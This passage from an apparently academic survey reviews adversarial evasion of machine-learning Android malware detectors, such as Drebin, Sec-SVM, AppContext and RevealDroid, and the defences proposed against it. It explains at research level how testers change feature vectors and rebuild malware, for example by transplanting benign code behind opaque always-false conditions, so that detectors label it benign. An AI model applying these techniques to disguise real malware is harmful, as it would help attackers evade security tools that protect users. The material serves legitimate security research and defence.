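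$$f(x') \;\ge\; s - \sum_{j\ \text{changed}} |w_j| \;\ge\; s - mk.$$

The detector labels the app benign only if $f(x') < 0$, which requires $mk > s$, so the tester must change more than $s/k$ features, whichever ones they choose.

To find the exact minimum number of changes, the tester lists every permitted change that lowers the score, either by removing a feature with a positive weight or by adding one with a negative weight. The tester then takes the changes that lower the score most, in order, until the total reduction exceeds $s$. No other choice needs fewer changes, because the effects add up.

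Suppose an app scores 2.4 above the threshold, and the two most useful features it lacks have weights of −1.5 and −1.2. Adding both lowers the score by 2.7, to 0.3 below the threshold, and the detector labels the app benign. One change isn't enough, because no single feature can lower the score by more than 1.5. If another detector gives the app the same score but has no weight larger than 0.25 in magnitude, the tester must change at least ten features, since 2.4/0.25 = 9.6.

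The example assumes that the score stays at 2.4 when the weights shrink, which is hard to achieve in practice. Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten changes neither the verdicts nor the number of features needed to flip one, because $s$ and $k$ shrink together. A cap helps only if malicious apps still score well above the threshold. With weights of at most 0.25 and no bias, an app needs at least ten suspicious features to reach 2.4, so a capped detector will have trouble detecting malware that has only a few.

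The number of available features matters for the same reason. In *An Investigation on Fragility of Machine Learning Classifiers in Android Malware Detection*, Rafiq, Aslam and colleagues (2022) tested detectors that used only 315 features, all derived from API calls. Changing at most four of them cut the detection rate of linear classifiers to 0%. This fits the explanation Grosse and colleagues gave for their smaller networks.

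### Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM puts the cap into the training of Drebin's classifier. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues start from a measure of sensitivity, defined as the fall in the score divided by the number of features changed:

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_1} \;\le\; \max_j |w_j|.$$

Rearranging this gives the bound $s/k$. If the weights of the $d$ features are scaled so that their sizes add up to 1, the largest is between $1/d$, when all features count equally, and 1, when a single feature decides everything, so a detector is hardest to flip when its weights are equal in size.

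An ordinary support vector machine chooses its weights by minimising the sum of two terms. Sec-SVM minimises the same sum but limits every weight:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\, w^\top w + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_j\le w_j^{\mathrm{ub}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is +1 for a malicious training app and −1 for a benign one. The first term favours small weights. The second penalises apps on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the constraint, $w_j^{\mathrm{lb}}$ and $w_j^{\mathrm{ub}}$ are the lowest and highest values that the weight of feature $j$ may take. Once a feature's weight reaches its limit, training can reduce the remaining errors only by giving more weight to other features, so the detector's decisions rely on more features.

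The first term already discourages large weights, but it isn't enough on its own. Demontis and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that explains why. Penalising the sum of squared weights amounts to preparing the detector for noise that changes every feature a little. When a tester instead changes a few features completely, the matching penalty is on the single largest weight.

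They tested the method on 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from Drebin's data. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 randomly chosen apps, set aside another 30,000 for testers who had to build a substitute detector, and used the rest for testing. From more than a million features, they kept the 10,000 whose frequencies differed most between malware and benign apps, which hardly affected Drebin's accuracy. Testers could add any feature but remove only those in the bytecode, since an app may stop working without its permissions. They measured the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

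| Classifier | Largest weight, on average | Changes that reduce detection to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM (Drebin) | about 2.5 | 2 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 15 |

These results are for a tester who knows all the weights. The detection rate counts all the malware in the test set, so the 40% that escaped includes the few per cent that each classifier missed before any change.

Demontis and colleagues describe the improvement as about tenfold, although an increase from 2 to 15 is only 7.5-fold. For apps with equal scores, the bound on the weights alone would give a factor of five, the ratio of the two detectors' largest weights. The rest may come from a difference between positive and negative weights. The chosen version of Sec-SVM allowed larger positive weights than negative ones, so adding a feature typical of benign apps lowered an app's score by less than 0.5. The most useful changes against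 the ordinary SVM were mostly additions, while those against Sec-SVM tended to be removals. This is a further advantage of Sec-SVM, because a tester can usually add something to a program more easily than remove it.

On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary classifier. The loss was small partly because the researchers chose the limits by scoring each candidate on its accuracy plus one hundredth of its detection rate under simulated attack. A more robust version could score highest only if it lost very little accuracy. They also trained a Sec-SVM on manifest features alone, reasoning that a tester could not remove any of those, but it was significantly worse at detecting ordinary malware.

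An older method than Sec-SVM for evening out the weights averages 50 classifiers, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. It had the highest detection rate on unaltered malware, over 96%, but its largest weight was about 1, and its detection rate fell more than Sec-SVM's when the tester knew the weights.

Capping the weights doesn't help once enough features have changed. In one scenario from Demontis and colleagues, the tester knew only the feature set and changed malware's features to match how often they occur in benign apps. This took more changes than an attack based on the weights, but eventually the malicious vectors became almost indistinguishable from benign ones. Demontis and colleagues concluded that no learning algorithm could then separate the two, and they attributed the weakness to the choice of features.

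### Eight testers with different knowledge

In *Quantifying the Impact of Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Machine Learning Based Android Malware Classifiers*, Abaid, Kaafar and Jha (2017) examined how much a tester needs to know about a detector to evade it. They defined eight testers, one for each combination of knowing or not knowing the training data, the feature set and the learning algorithm. Each tester builds the best copy of the detector that its knowledge allows, then uses the copy's weights to decide which features to remove from a malicious app and which benign features to add.

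Abaid and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of Drebin that detected 92% of malware. They altered only the 1,010 test samples it had detected, so detection started at 100% and any drop from there is the evasion rate. In the setting they considered practical, the tester could add any feature but could remove only API calls, component names and network addresses.

The fully informed tester reduced detection to 0% by changing fewer than 25 features. Abaid and colleagues count "adding and removing *n* features" as *n* changes, although it alters 2*n* entries, so the true number may be up to twice as high. Testers who knew only the training data or only the feature set also reduced detection to 0%. The tester who had none of the fully informed tester's information reduced it to 12%.

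The ability to add features made a large difference. The tester who knew only the training data could not lower detection below 55% by removing features. In some runs detection rose again as removals increased, because once an app had no suspicious features left, the procedure began to remove ones that made it look benign.

The tester behind the 12% result was not really blind. This tester guessed that the detector used permissions and API calls, a sensible guess for Android, and Drebin does use both. Abaid and colleagues acknowledge that Drebin extracts so many kinds of feature that they couldn't find a set that did not overlap with it. The tester also trained a copy of the detector with malware from Drebin's own collection, although the researchers had removed those samples from the detector's training data. A real outsider would have to find other samples, and the copy might match the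 detector less closely.

Testers hardly needed to know which algorithm a linear detector used. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines learn weights similar enough that a tester can use one to attack the other.

Abaid and colleagues then replaced Drebin's linear classifier with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and with a neural network. Both generally withstood the changes better. When the tester didn't know the feature set, the forest showed almost no decline. The most successful of these blind attacks left detection at 78% for the forest and 23% for the neural network. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* suggests that the forest resists because each tree uses only some of the features, so a handful of changes is very unlikely to affect every tree.

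Even so, these results only weakly support the recommendation that developers switch to a non-linear classifier. On the original Drebin data, where less than 5% of the apps are malicious, the random forest detected only 4% of the malware. With equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, it detected 50%. A detector that misses at least half of all malware is of little use, and the samples it does detect may well be the most blatant, which would be harder to disguise.

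Abaid and colleagues also tested the neural network with an unsuitable attack, which can make a detector appear robust. They reasoned that a tester can't read feature weights from a neural network, so they used a different classifier to choose every change. But Grosse and colleagues had already calculated a network's gradients directly and fooled it in most cases by only adding entries to the manifest.

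### Whether the edited vector belongs to a working app

Researchers at the time recognised the main objection to these tests, which is that an edited feature vector may describe an app that crashes or that no developer could build. A benign verdict on such a vector reveals no weakness in the detector. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) notes that altered malware has to meet further constraints, whereas a picture with altered pixels is still a valid picture.

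Demontis and colleagues regard adding features as generally safe, especially in the manifest. In the bytecode, a tester can add code that never runs, but a detector could ignore it by analysing only code that can execute. Removing an API call is harder, because the code that conceals it may contain other calls that look suspicious. One wrong change can also make Android's integrity checks close the app. They conclude that changing many features without damaging the malware might be very difficult. This supports their case for Sec-SVM, since a detector that forces the tester to make fifteen changes instead of two gives the tester more chances to break the app.

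Abaid and colleagues edited feature vectors because altering a thousand apps by hand would have taken too long, and the source code they could recover was often obfuscated or full of errors. They did modify one real app, a variant of DroidKungFu. Disguising 15 of the 25 most incriminating features that seemed possible to hide was enough to get a benign verdict after they rebuilt the app and extracted its features again. This shows, for one sample, that the features can disappear from a rebuilt file. They argued from the way they had disguised the calls that the app would still do the same things, but they don't report running it.

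Some evidence suggests that defences designed for edited vectors may not carry over to edited files. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), researchers trained malware detectors to resist changes in feature space, then tested them on changes made in working malware. Some detectors were not robust enough, but others, which used a file's content instead of its structure, resisted the changes quite well. Pierazzi and colleagues later ran the corresponding test on Sec-SVM with edited programs. Such tests have not settled whether the defences carry over, since *DroidBreaker* (2026) describes existing attacks that edit programs as "largely ineffective" despite the claims made for them.

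A feature-space test can still give a lower bound on how many features a working mutant must change to get a benign verdict. Every working app has a vector, so the vectors a tester can reach by editing programs are a subset of those reachable by editing entries freely. If no vector with fewer than ten changed entries gets a benign verdict, no working mutant with fewer than ten changed features does either. For a linear detector, $s/k$ gives such a guarantee without any experiment. If changing two entries flips the verdict, the detector is sensitive to those two features, but there may be no working app that differs from the original in just those two.

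The guarantee also applies to the number of features changed, not the effort of changing them, and a single operation on a program can change hundreds. Demontis and colleagues ran about 10,500 rewritten samples from Maiorca and colleagues through the same classifiers. Encrypting an app's classes removed a large share of its bytecode features at once. Yet at a false-alarm rate of 1%, every classifier still detected at least 90% of the samples under every kind of obfuscation, perhaps partly because some of the original samples were also in Drebin's data. The obfuscation tool changed far more than two features per app, but it did not choose them by their weights, and it left the manifest almost untouched.

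## Size and kind of change in mutated programs, 2017 to 2018

Editing feature vectors lets a tester pick the most damaging changes but produces no app, while obfuscation tools produce real apps but change them without regard to the detector's features. In *Malware Detection in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Yang, Kong and colleagues tried to combine targeted changes with working apps. Their method, Malware Recomposition Variation (MRV), alters an app's bytecode in ways likely to mislead a detector, runs the mutated app, and discards it if it crashes or no longer carries out the malicious act.

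### A detector that reads context

Yang and colleagues tested their mutants on two learned detectors, Drebin and AppContext. Drebin records which strings an app contains, while AppContext records the circumstances in which an app does something sensitive.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2015) explain the idea in *AppContext* with MoonSms, an app that supplies festive greetings for text messages and also carries a malicious payload. It sends messages in three situations: when the user taps "Send", when the phone's signal strength changes between 11 pm and 5 am, and when the app opens at least 12 hours after its last connection. The user asked only for the message that follows the tap, but every message goes through the same system function under the same permission, so Drebin's vector can't distinguish them.

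AppContext creates a vector for each context in which an app makes a sensitive call. The vector contains the call and its permission, the event that triggers it, and 142 yes-or-no entries for things the code checks beforehand, such as the time or a database record. A classifier labels each vector, and AppContext labels the whole app malicious if any of its vectors is labeled malicious.

In the 2015 evaluation, AppContext detected 192 of 202 malicious apps and raised false alarms on 27 benign ones, about 4%. When Yang, Xiao and colleagues removed the context and kept only calls and permissions, it detected 169 and raised 78 false alarms. When they kept only the context, it detected 187 and raised 27 false alarms, so the circumstances of a call were more informative than the call itself. The analysis was slow, averaging almost 11 minutes per app, and the researchers excluded 162 apps that exceeded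 an 80-minute limit.

### What MRV changes and what it keeps

MRV divides an app's features in a similar way. The essential feature is the sensitive resource that the malware uses, for instance the call that sends a text message, and MRV leaves it alone. It changes three contextual features:

- the trigger, which is the event that starts the malicious act;
- the location, which is the kind of component in which the code runs;
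- the control, which is the set of conditions that must hold before the act goes ahead.

Yang and colleagues give the example of DougaLeaker, which collects the phone's identifier and number when the app opens. A background service then sends them out by text message at night. In the mutant, the process starts when the user taps a button, and an activity sends the message instead of a service. The message, its recipient and the night-time condition stay the same.

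MRV changes a trigger or a location by moving code within the app. It changes a control by transplantation, which means copying working code from another app that makes the same sensitive call under different conditions. Copying existing code is less likely to break the program than inventing new conditions, because conditions tend to depend on many other parts of an app.

It is debatable whether such a mutant behaves like the original. DougaLeaker's mutant sends nothing until someone taps the button, so it may steal less. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether their mutants had become less profitable or easier for a person to spot. AppContext treats the trigger as evidence of intent, and a message sent after a tap is more like benign behaviour. If AppContext passes that mutant, the error is easier to excuse than a Drebin error caused by a service's name would be.

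### Two ways of choosing the changes

MRV's evolution strategy imitates what malware authors have already done. For each malware family, the researchers compared the samples in pairs. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the sets of sensitive calls in two apps, their similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{|P_i\cap P_j|}{|P_i\cup P_j|}.$$

Where this was high enough, they matched up the contexts in which both apps made each call, and used the remaining differences to draw a family tree. They then counted how often each kind of contextual change had occurred among relatives and ranked the changes by

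$$R(i)=0.1\,F(i)+0.9\,N(i),$$

where $N(i)$ is the count for change $i$, and $F(i)$ is 1 if the change occurred at all and 0 otherwise. $F$ has no effect on the order, since it is 1 whenever the count is above zero, so MRV simply tries the most frequent changes first.

Some real samples had changed all three contextual features at once. An earlier version of one checked the phone's network whenever the connection changed. A later version waited for the user to unlock the phone, an event unrelated to the network, then ran the check from a background service on a timer.

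In the confusion strategy, MRV looks for contexts that occur in both malware and benign apps. It ranks them by how many benign apps share them and tries to give the malicious call one of the top ten. If a call appears in none of the shared contexts, MRV uses the shared contexts of another call that often occurs beside it in code. The researchers avoided contexts found only in benign apps because adopting one was likely to break the malicious behavior.

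Neither strategy needs the detector's score or weights, so Yang and colleagues call their tester black-box. That seems fair for Drebin, but the tester had an advantage against AppContext because MRV changes triggers and controls, the same contextual features that AppContext reads. Wei Yang was the lead author on both MRV and AppContext, and his dissertation, *Adversarial-resilience assurance for mobile security systems* (Yang, 2018), presents them as parts of one project.

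### Obfuscated, random and guided mutants

The researchers began with 1,917 malicious and 1,935 benign apps. Both detectors and a majority of seven antivirus engines recognised 1,739 of the malicious apps. But most of these crashed under 5,000 random user events even before mutation, often because their servers no longer responded. That left 409, less than a quarter, which may not be typical of the rest.

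To test its mutants, MRV rejected changes whose effects might spread from one component to others, compared logs of the malicious calls before and after mutation, and ran each mutant through another 5,000 random events. Yang and colleagues concede that these checks show only that the app didn't crash and that the malicious statements ran. Later researchers criticised the mutants as unstable.

For comparison, the researchers made mutants by ordinary obfuscation and by choosing new contextual features at random. They trained each detector with three learning algorithms and counted a mutant as missed only if all three versions missed it. The table gives their counts, with the share of working mutants in brackets.

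| | Obfuscation | Random | Evolution | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with a working mutant | 409 | 121 | 314 | 58 |
| Working mutants | 1,008 | 212 | 638 | 58 |
| Missed by most antivirus engines | 125 (12%) | 113 (53%) | 512 (80%) | 53 (91%) |
| Missed by Drebin | 0 | 111 (52%) | 460 (72%) | 58 (100%) |
| Missed by AppContext | 0 | 2 (1%) | 97 (15%) | 56 (97%) |

Obfuscation alone fooled neither learned detector in 1,008 attempts, which agrees with Demontis and colleagues' earlier finding for Drebin. The other mutants were also obfuscated before MRV changed their context, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of context changes alone. This probably matters little for Drebin and AppContext, but it may matter more for the antivirus engines, which missed 12% of the apps that were only obfuscated.

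MRV generated more than 320,000 random mutants, but only 212 ran, about one in 1,500. This strongly supports the objection to editing vectors freely. Half of those 212 evaded Drebin, so evading it took little skill once an app worked, and the main benefit of guidance may have been to produce working apps. AppContext, however, missed only two of the 212.

Together the two guided strategies produced 696 working mutants, of which 518 (74%) evaded Drebin and 153 (22%) evaded AppContext. The evasion rate against AppContext was 15% for evolution mutants and 97% for confusion mutants. A confusion mutant has a context that many benign apps share, so it is nearly certain to evade a detector that classifies by context. However, the confusion strategy generated more than 1,000 mutants, and only 58 of them ran.

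These rates are shares of mutants, not of original samples. The 696 mutants came from 341 samples, and a sample with several evasive mutants counts several times. The share of samples for which MRV found at least one evasive mutant could therefore be higher or lower than these rates.

### Trigger, location and control

For the 638 mutants from the evolution strategy, Yang and colleagues also report which kind of feature MRV had changed. The evasion rates by kind are:

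| Change | Working mutants | Evaded Drebin | Evaded AppContext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 178 | 73 (41%) | 21 (12%) |
| Location | 316 | 272 (86%) | 15 (5%) |
| Control | 144 | 115 (80%) | 61 (42%) |

AppContext's results follow fairly directly from its features. They don't include the kind of component in which a call runs, so moving the call should not affect detection, and only 5% of the location mutants evaded it. Those few may also have differed in their conditions, since MRV sometimes had to add a condition when it moved code between components. Control mutants change the conditions that AppContext reads. In the 2015 evaluation, conditions alone identified 71% of the malicious calls and triggering events alone identified 50%, so changing the conditions could reduce detection more. AppContext labels a whole app malicious if it finds one malicious call, which probably kept all three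 evasion rates down, because a tester who disguises one call may leave another detectable.

Drebin's results are harder to explain. Like AppContext, it has no feature for where a call occurs, yet it missed 86% of the mutants in which MRV had moved a call. Yang and colleagues attribute its weakness to its many syntactic features, which are taken from the app's text without analyzing how its parts work together. Malware authors copy one another's code, so incidental details appear in many malicious training apps and few benign ones, and a classifier learns them as signs of malware. Moving code to a new component can disturb some of these details, especially the component names and intents in the manifest. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report which of Drebin's features changed.

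The MRV paper concludes that location changes work best against syntactic detectors, and control changes against semantic detectors, which analyse what the code does. It bases this on the number of evasive mutants of each kind, which depends partly on how many mutants MRV managed to build. The evasion rates support the conclusion for Drebin and AppContext, but not for the antivirus engines, which missed 97% of the control mutants and 94% of the location mutants.

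The order in which MRV made the changes complicates the comparison. It altered the trigger first, then the location, then the control, because this order goes from the easiest kind of transplantation to the hardest. If each step built on the previous one, a control mutant would contain up to three kinds of change and a trigger mutant only one, so the control mutants' higher evasion rate could reflect a bigger change. Yang and colleagues describe the process as iterative but don't say explicitly whether a mutant kept its earlier changes. They do say that each change to the obfuscated mutants was made on top of the last successful one, so the same may well be true here.

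The kind of change must account for at least part of the difference in evasion rates. Both detectors examined the same mutants, so if only the amount of change mattered, the three groups should rank in the same order for both. From location to control, however, Drebin's evasion rate falls slightly while AppContext's rises almost ninefold. The rates for individual kinds of change are less certain, and separating their effects would require an experiment that changed only one feature in each mutant.

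### How many mutations an app can bear

Yang and colleagues tried up to ten mutations per app because programs often stopped working beyond that. They attribute the confusion strategy's low yield to the larger number of features it has to change. Most of the unsuccessful control mutants never reached the malicious act, in some cases because a transplanted condition contradicted one already in the code.

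In 44 cases a mutant evaded detection after fewer than three mutations, and these cases revealed 17 dominant features with an outsized influence on the verdict. They make up at most 9% of the mutants that evaded Drebin and at most 29% of those that evaded AppContext, so most evasive mutants had three or more mutations. The researchers don't give evasion rates for each number of mutations, so the fall in detection can't be plotted change by change, as it was in the tests on edited vectors.

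The numbers are also not comparable with those from edited vectors. A single mutation in MRV moves a block of code and everything it depends on, and that move may change many vector entries or none.

### Three defences against MRV

Yang and colleagues then tried three ways to make the detectors more robust. For adversarial training, they added a random half of the mutants to the training data and tested on the other half. They also limited the weights of the 17 dominant features, a narrower version of Sec-SVM's cap on every weight. The third defence, the variant detector, is a separate classifier that checks every app the main detector has labelled benign. It pairs the app with each known malware sample and uses the differences between their contexts to predict whether one derives from the other.

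On AppContext with a support vector machine, all three defences improved detection of the mutants. With the variant detector, AppContext performed nearly as well on the mutants as it had on unaltered malware. This defence suits the problem because a mutant derives from a known sample, and the classifier had learned to recognise the traces of such changes.

The researchers tested the defences on real, unmutated malware that the detectors had missed, to see whether the defences had learned only patterns specific to MRV. They allowed false alarms on up to 6% of benign apps.

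| Defence | Samples AppContext missed | Samples Drebin missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 38 |
| Limits on dominant weights | 152 | 23 |
| Adversarial training | 125 | 19 |
| Variant detector | 106 | 8 |

These are real gains, though a false-alarm rate of 6% is far above the 1% at which Arp and colleagues evaluated Drebin. The results on mutants are weaker evidence for adversarial training. A random split can put one mutant of a sample in the training set and another in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise a variant of a program it has already seen. The researchers also don't report running MRV again on the strengthened detectors, so the test used mutants that MRV had generated to evade the original detectors.

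The top row of the table shows that, without any defence, AppContext missed 9% of the 1,917 unmutated malware samples and Drebin missed 2%. A developer who replaced Drebin with AppContext would catch more of MRV's mutants but less of the malware already in circulation. In his dissertation, Yang proposed another detector, EnMobile, and reported substantially better precision and recall for it than for AppContext or Drebin. He designed it to withstand obfuscation, but MRV had exposed a different weakness.

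### Changing the family instead of the verdict

A detector that sorts malware into families can be brittle even when it never mistakes malware for a benign app. Analysts use the family label in triage to decide which suspicious files to study closely. They may take a long time to examine a new kind of malware if the detector assigns it to a familiar family.

*Picking on the family* (Calleja, Martín and colleagues, 2018) tested RevealDroid with a tool called IagoDroid. RevealDroid is a classifier whose features are API calls, intents and information flows, which are paths along which data travels from a source to an outlet. It uses a decision tree, which checks one feature at a time and follows a branch according to the result. The researchers trained it on 1,919 malware samples from 29 families in Drebin's data, and it identified the correct family for 88% of the test samples.

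IagoDroid runs an evolutionary search with 50 candidates per generation and may add features but never remove any. A candidate scores better when RevealDroid assigns a lower probability to the true family. For 28 of the 29 families, the search found a mislabelled candidate in its first generation, usually with a single added feature.

For 15 of those families, the most frequent addition was the same intent, which announces a change of input method, such as a new keyboard. RevealDroid assigned every app with this intent to the BaseBridge family, whatever else the app contained. IagoDroid failed only with BaseBridge, because those samples already had the intent and IagoDroid could not remove it.

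The mutants did not resemble the families whose labels they received. Calleja and colleagues calculated that making a GinMaster sample resemble DroidKungFu would take between 500 and 16,000 additions, not counting the features it would have to lose. IagoDroid obtained the DroidKungFu label with only one addition. In a decision tree, the result of one test near the root can send an app down a different branch, where the classifier may never test the features that marked its true family.

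The average of about one change should be read with caution. Calleja and colleagues included samples that RevealDroid had mislabelled from the start. These needed no change, which is why the average for several families is below one. The search also worked on feature vectors, and the researchers rebuilt only one app by hand, a member of the Plankton family. They confirmed that its extracted features included the new intent and that its label had changed to BaseBridge. They describe the additions as harmless because the new code would never run, but they don't report testing the rebuilt app's behaviour. Their result is therefore closer to those of Grosse and colleagues than to MRV's, which came from hundreds of mutants that had passed tests. A family label is also easier to change than a malicious verdict, because there are many more boundaries between 29 families than between malicious and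 benign apps, and a mutant can cross one and still count as malware.

As a defence, Calleja and colleagues divided the features at random among several decision trees and raised an alarm whenever the trees' majority vote disagreed with RevealDroid's label. If a mutant has one added feature, only the tree that uses that feature can change its vote. With 14 trees, the system caught 99.1% of mutants with about one to three added features. It caught fewer as the number of additions rose, and it raised false alarms on 8% to 13.5% of unaltered malware. The mutants were made to deceive RevealDroid alone, so the 99.1% doesn't apply to mutants chosen to fool the voting trees as well. Those would probably need more changes, which would be harder to make in a working app.

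## Conditions a mutated program must meet, 2019 to 2020

By 2019, researchers had tested learned detectors on inputs ranging from edited feature vectors to apps that had passed run-time checks. The evasion rates are hard to compare because a tester who accepts mutants that don't run has far more changes to choose from than one who rejects them, and will usually report a higher rate.

In a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues proposed a common set of conditions for problem-space tests. They also ran such a test on Drebin and Sec-SVM, and every mutant they completed evaded detection.

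### From a vector back to an app

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term "feature mapping" for the function $\Phi$ that turns an app $z$ into its vector $x$. Once a tester has found a change $\delta$ to the vector that would fool the detector, they would like to reverse the mapping to get an app whose vector is $x+\delta$.

The mapping from apps to feature vectors has no inverse because many apps can share one vector and some vectors match no possible app. For example, Drebin infers the permissions an app uses from the permission-protected calls in its bytecode, so no app can have a 1 for using the permission to send text messages and a 0 for every call that needs it.

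Image classifiers have no inverse mapping either, but their feature mapping is differentiable, so a slight change to a pixel causes a slight change in the features. The tester can calculate how each pixel affects the score and adjust the picture directly. Drebin's mapping, which disassembles an app and lists the strings it finds, isn't differentiable, so the tester has to change the program, extract the features again and check how close they are to the intended vector.

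### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues ask testers to declare four things before they start. In the table, $z'$ is the mutant.

| Constraint | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The tester made $z'$ using only changes from a declared set $\mathcal T$ | The tester may add code but not remove any |
| Preserved semantics | $z$ and $z'$ give the same result on every test in a suite $\Upsilon$ | Both apps send the same data to the same server |
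| Plausibility | $z'$ passes every check in a set $\Pi$, usually made by a person | The added code looks as if a developer wrote it |
| Robustness to preprocessing | $A(z')=z'$ for every cleaning step $A$ in a set $\Lambda$ | A tool that deletes unused code leaves the additions in place |

Together the four conditions form the problem-space constraints, $\Gamma$. They restrict how the vector can change, and Pierazzi and colleagues call these restrictions $\Omega$. For example, if the tester may only add code, then no entry in Drebin's vector may go from 1 to 0. Some conditions on a program, such as a limit on the app's size, have no counterpart in the vector.

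Earlier researchers had mentioned each of these constraints, but not as a set. Pierazzi and colleagues used the set to describe ten earlier attacks on pictures, speech, text, PDF files and several kinds of program, which made the gaps in those attacks easy to see. They object that a cleaning tool could detect and remove the manifest entries Grosse and colleagues added, because the code never uses the new permissions and no class implements the new components. They also note that Yang and colleagues didn't specify which cleaning steps their mutants would survive, and that the mutations may have changed what the malware does.

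DougaLeaker's mutant waits for a tap before it steals anything, so whether it is equivalent to the original depends on the test suite. The two are equivalent if the suite checks only that the text message goes out after some sequence of events, but not if it checks that the message goes out without a tap. Pierazzi and colleagues don't settle which suite is right, but a tester who follows them has to say which one applies.

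The framework's main limit is that it makes a tester's standards visible but sets no minimum, so a mutant can satisfy all four constraints because the tester chose easy checks. Plausibility is especially hard to compare, since it depends on human judgement and few researchers have asked people to inspect mutants.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace one condition on the 2020 list, robustness to preprocessing, with "absent artifacts".

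### When an evasive program exists

Let $\mathbf T$ be a sequence of changes to the program, so that $\mathbf T(z)$ is the mutant. The notation $\mathbf T(z)\models\Gamma$ means that the mutant meets all four constraints, and $\delta\models\Omega$ means that the restrictions on the vector permit the change $\delta$. As before, $f$ is the detector's score, and a negative score means "benign". Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition:

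$$\exists\,\mathbf T:\ \mathbf T(z)\models\Gamma\ \text{ and }\ f(\Phi(\mathbf T(z)))<0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\exists\,\delta\models\Omega:\ f(x+\delta)<0.$$

An evasive program can exist only if some permitted change to the feature vector would also evade the detector, because every mutant has a vector and the constraints on programs are at least as strict as those on vectors. This general reasoning is why a feature-space test can set a lower bound.

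The condition is useful mainly for ruling out evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss monotonic classifiers, in which an added feature can never lower the score. If the tester can only add features, no permitted change to the vector makes a detected app look benign, so the tester knows without building any mutants that no mutant of a detected app can evade the classifier. However, Pierazzi and colleagues cite tests on Windows malware in which such classifiers raised many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. They also suggest that a tester might start from a benign app and add only a small amount of malicious code, a case the argument doesn't cover.

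This way of ruling out evasion works only if the restrictions on the vector follow from those on the program. The limit of 20 additions in the test by Grosse and colleagues doesn't, because a developer can add more than 20 lines to a manifest. A sample that was still detected after 20 additions may have a mutant that evades detection with 30.

The sufficient condition has two parts:

$$\exists\,\delta^*\models\Omega:\ f(x+\delta^*)<0,$$

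$$\forall\,\delta\models\Omega\ \ \exists\,\mathbf T:\ \mathbf T(z)\models\Gamma\ \text{ and }\ \Phi(\mathbf T(z))=x+\delta.$$

The first line repeats the necessary condition. The second requires the tester to know, for every permitted change to the vector, how to change the program so that it has exactly the resulting vector. When both hold, an evasive program exists and the tester can find it by altering the required features one at a time.

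One suitable $\mathbf T$ is enough for an evasive program to exist. Pierazzi and colleagues require the stronger condition in the second line because a tester may never find that $\mathbf T$. Images meet this condition because a tester can set each pixel separately. Apps usually don't, but it may hold for some of their features, and the tester can then search only those.

### Side-effect features

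Apps usually fail the sufficient condition because a tester can rarely change one feature and nothing else. An added API call needs valid parameters, the code that prepares them, and any classes that this code refers to. All of these can put further strings into the app, and Drebin reads those strings too. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as a vector $\eta$:

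$$\Phi(\mathbf T(z))=x+\delta+\eta.$$

For a linear detector with weights $w$, the score changes by $w^\top\delta+w^\top\eta$. The tester chooses $\delta$ to make the first term negative but has little control over the second.

Take an invented example. A detector gives a certain web address a weight of −1.0, because it occurs mostly in benign apps, and the tester wants to add it to a malicious one. In the benign app that supplies it, the address belongs to a class that also reads the phone's identity number and runs an external command. The tester copies the whole class so that the code remains complete, and these two features have weights of +0.6 and +0.7. The score changes by

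$$-1.0+0.6+0.7=+0.3,$$

so the addition makes the app look more malicious than before.

The result also depends on the app that receives the code. If the malware already runs external commands, its entry for that feature is 1, and a second copy adds nothing. The same class then changes the score by −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4, which helps the tester. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that a tester generally can't calculate the exact effect of adding code to a program in advance, though *DroidBreaker* disputes this for Drebin.

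Side effects matter most when a mutant only just crosses the threshold. Suppose the tester expects a final score of −0.2 and an unforeseen feature adds 0.3. The score is then +0.1, so the detector still raises an alarm. A tester can allow for this by aiming for a lower score, but this requires adding more code.

### The transplantation experiment

The apps came from AndroZoo, a large collection of timestamped Android apps from different stores. Pierazzi and colleagues used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They labelled an app benign if no scanner on VirusTotal flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and left out the rest. They split the apps at random, using 66% for training and 34% for testing.

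The tester targeted Drebin's ordinary linear classifier and Sec-SVM, which used the same 10,000 features. The tester had full access to each detector, including its weights, and mutated only malware that the detector had recognised.

The researchers looked for benign apps containing features with strongly negative weights, then transplanted the code around such a feature, along with its dependencies, into the malware. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not change the malicious act or its circumstances.

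The researchers designed the mutants to meet all four constraints. The tester could only add code, and didn't use obfuscation, because antivirus companies often treat heavily obfuscated apps as suspicious. To preserve the malware's behaviour, they placed the added code behind conditions that are always false, so it never runs. They also excluded additions that would register the app for events it had not handled before. Otherwise, a user opening a PDF file might see the malware listed as an available reader.

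For plausibility, they relied on the transplanted code having come from real apps. They also restricted permissions, because the search tended to add too many. For robustness to preprocessing, they wrote the false conditions so that a program analysing the code would find it very hard to prove them false. A cleaning tool could then not identify the benign code as unused.

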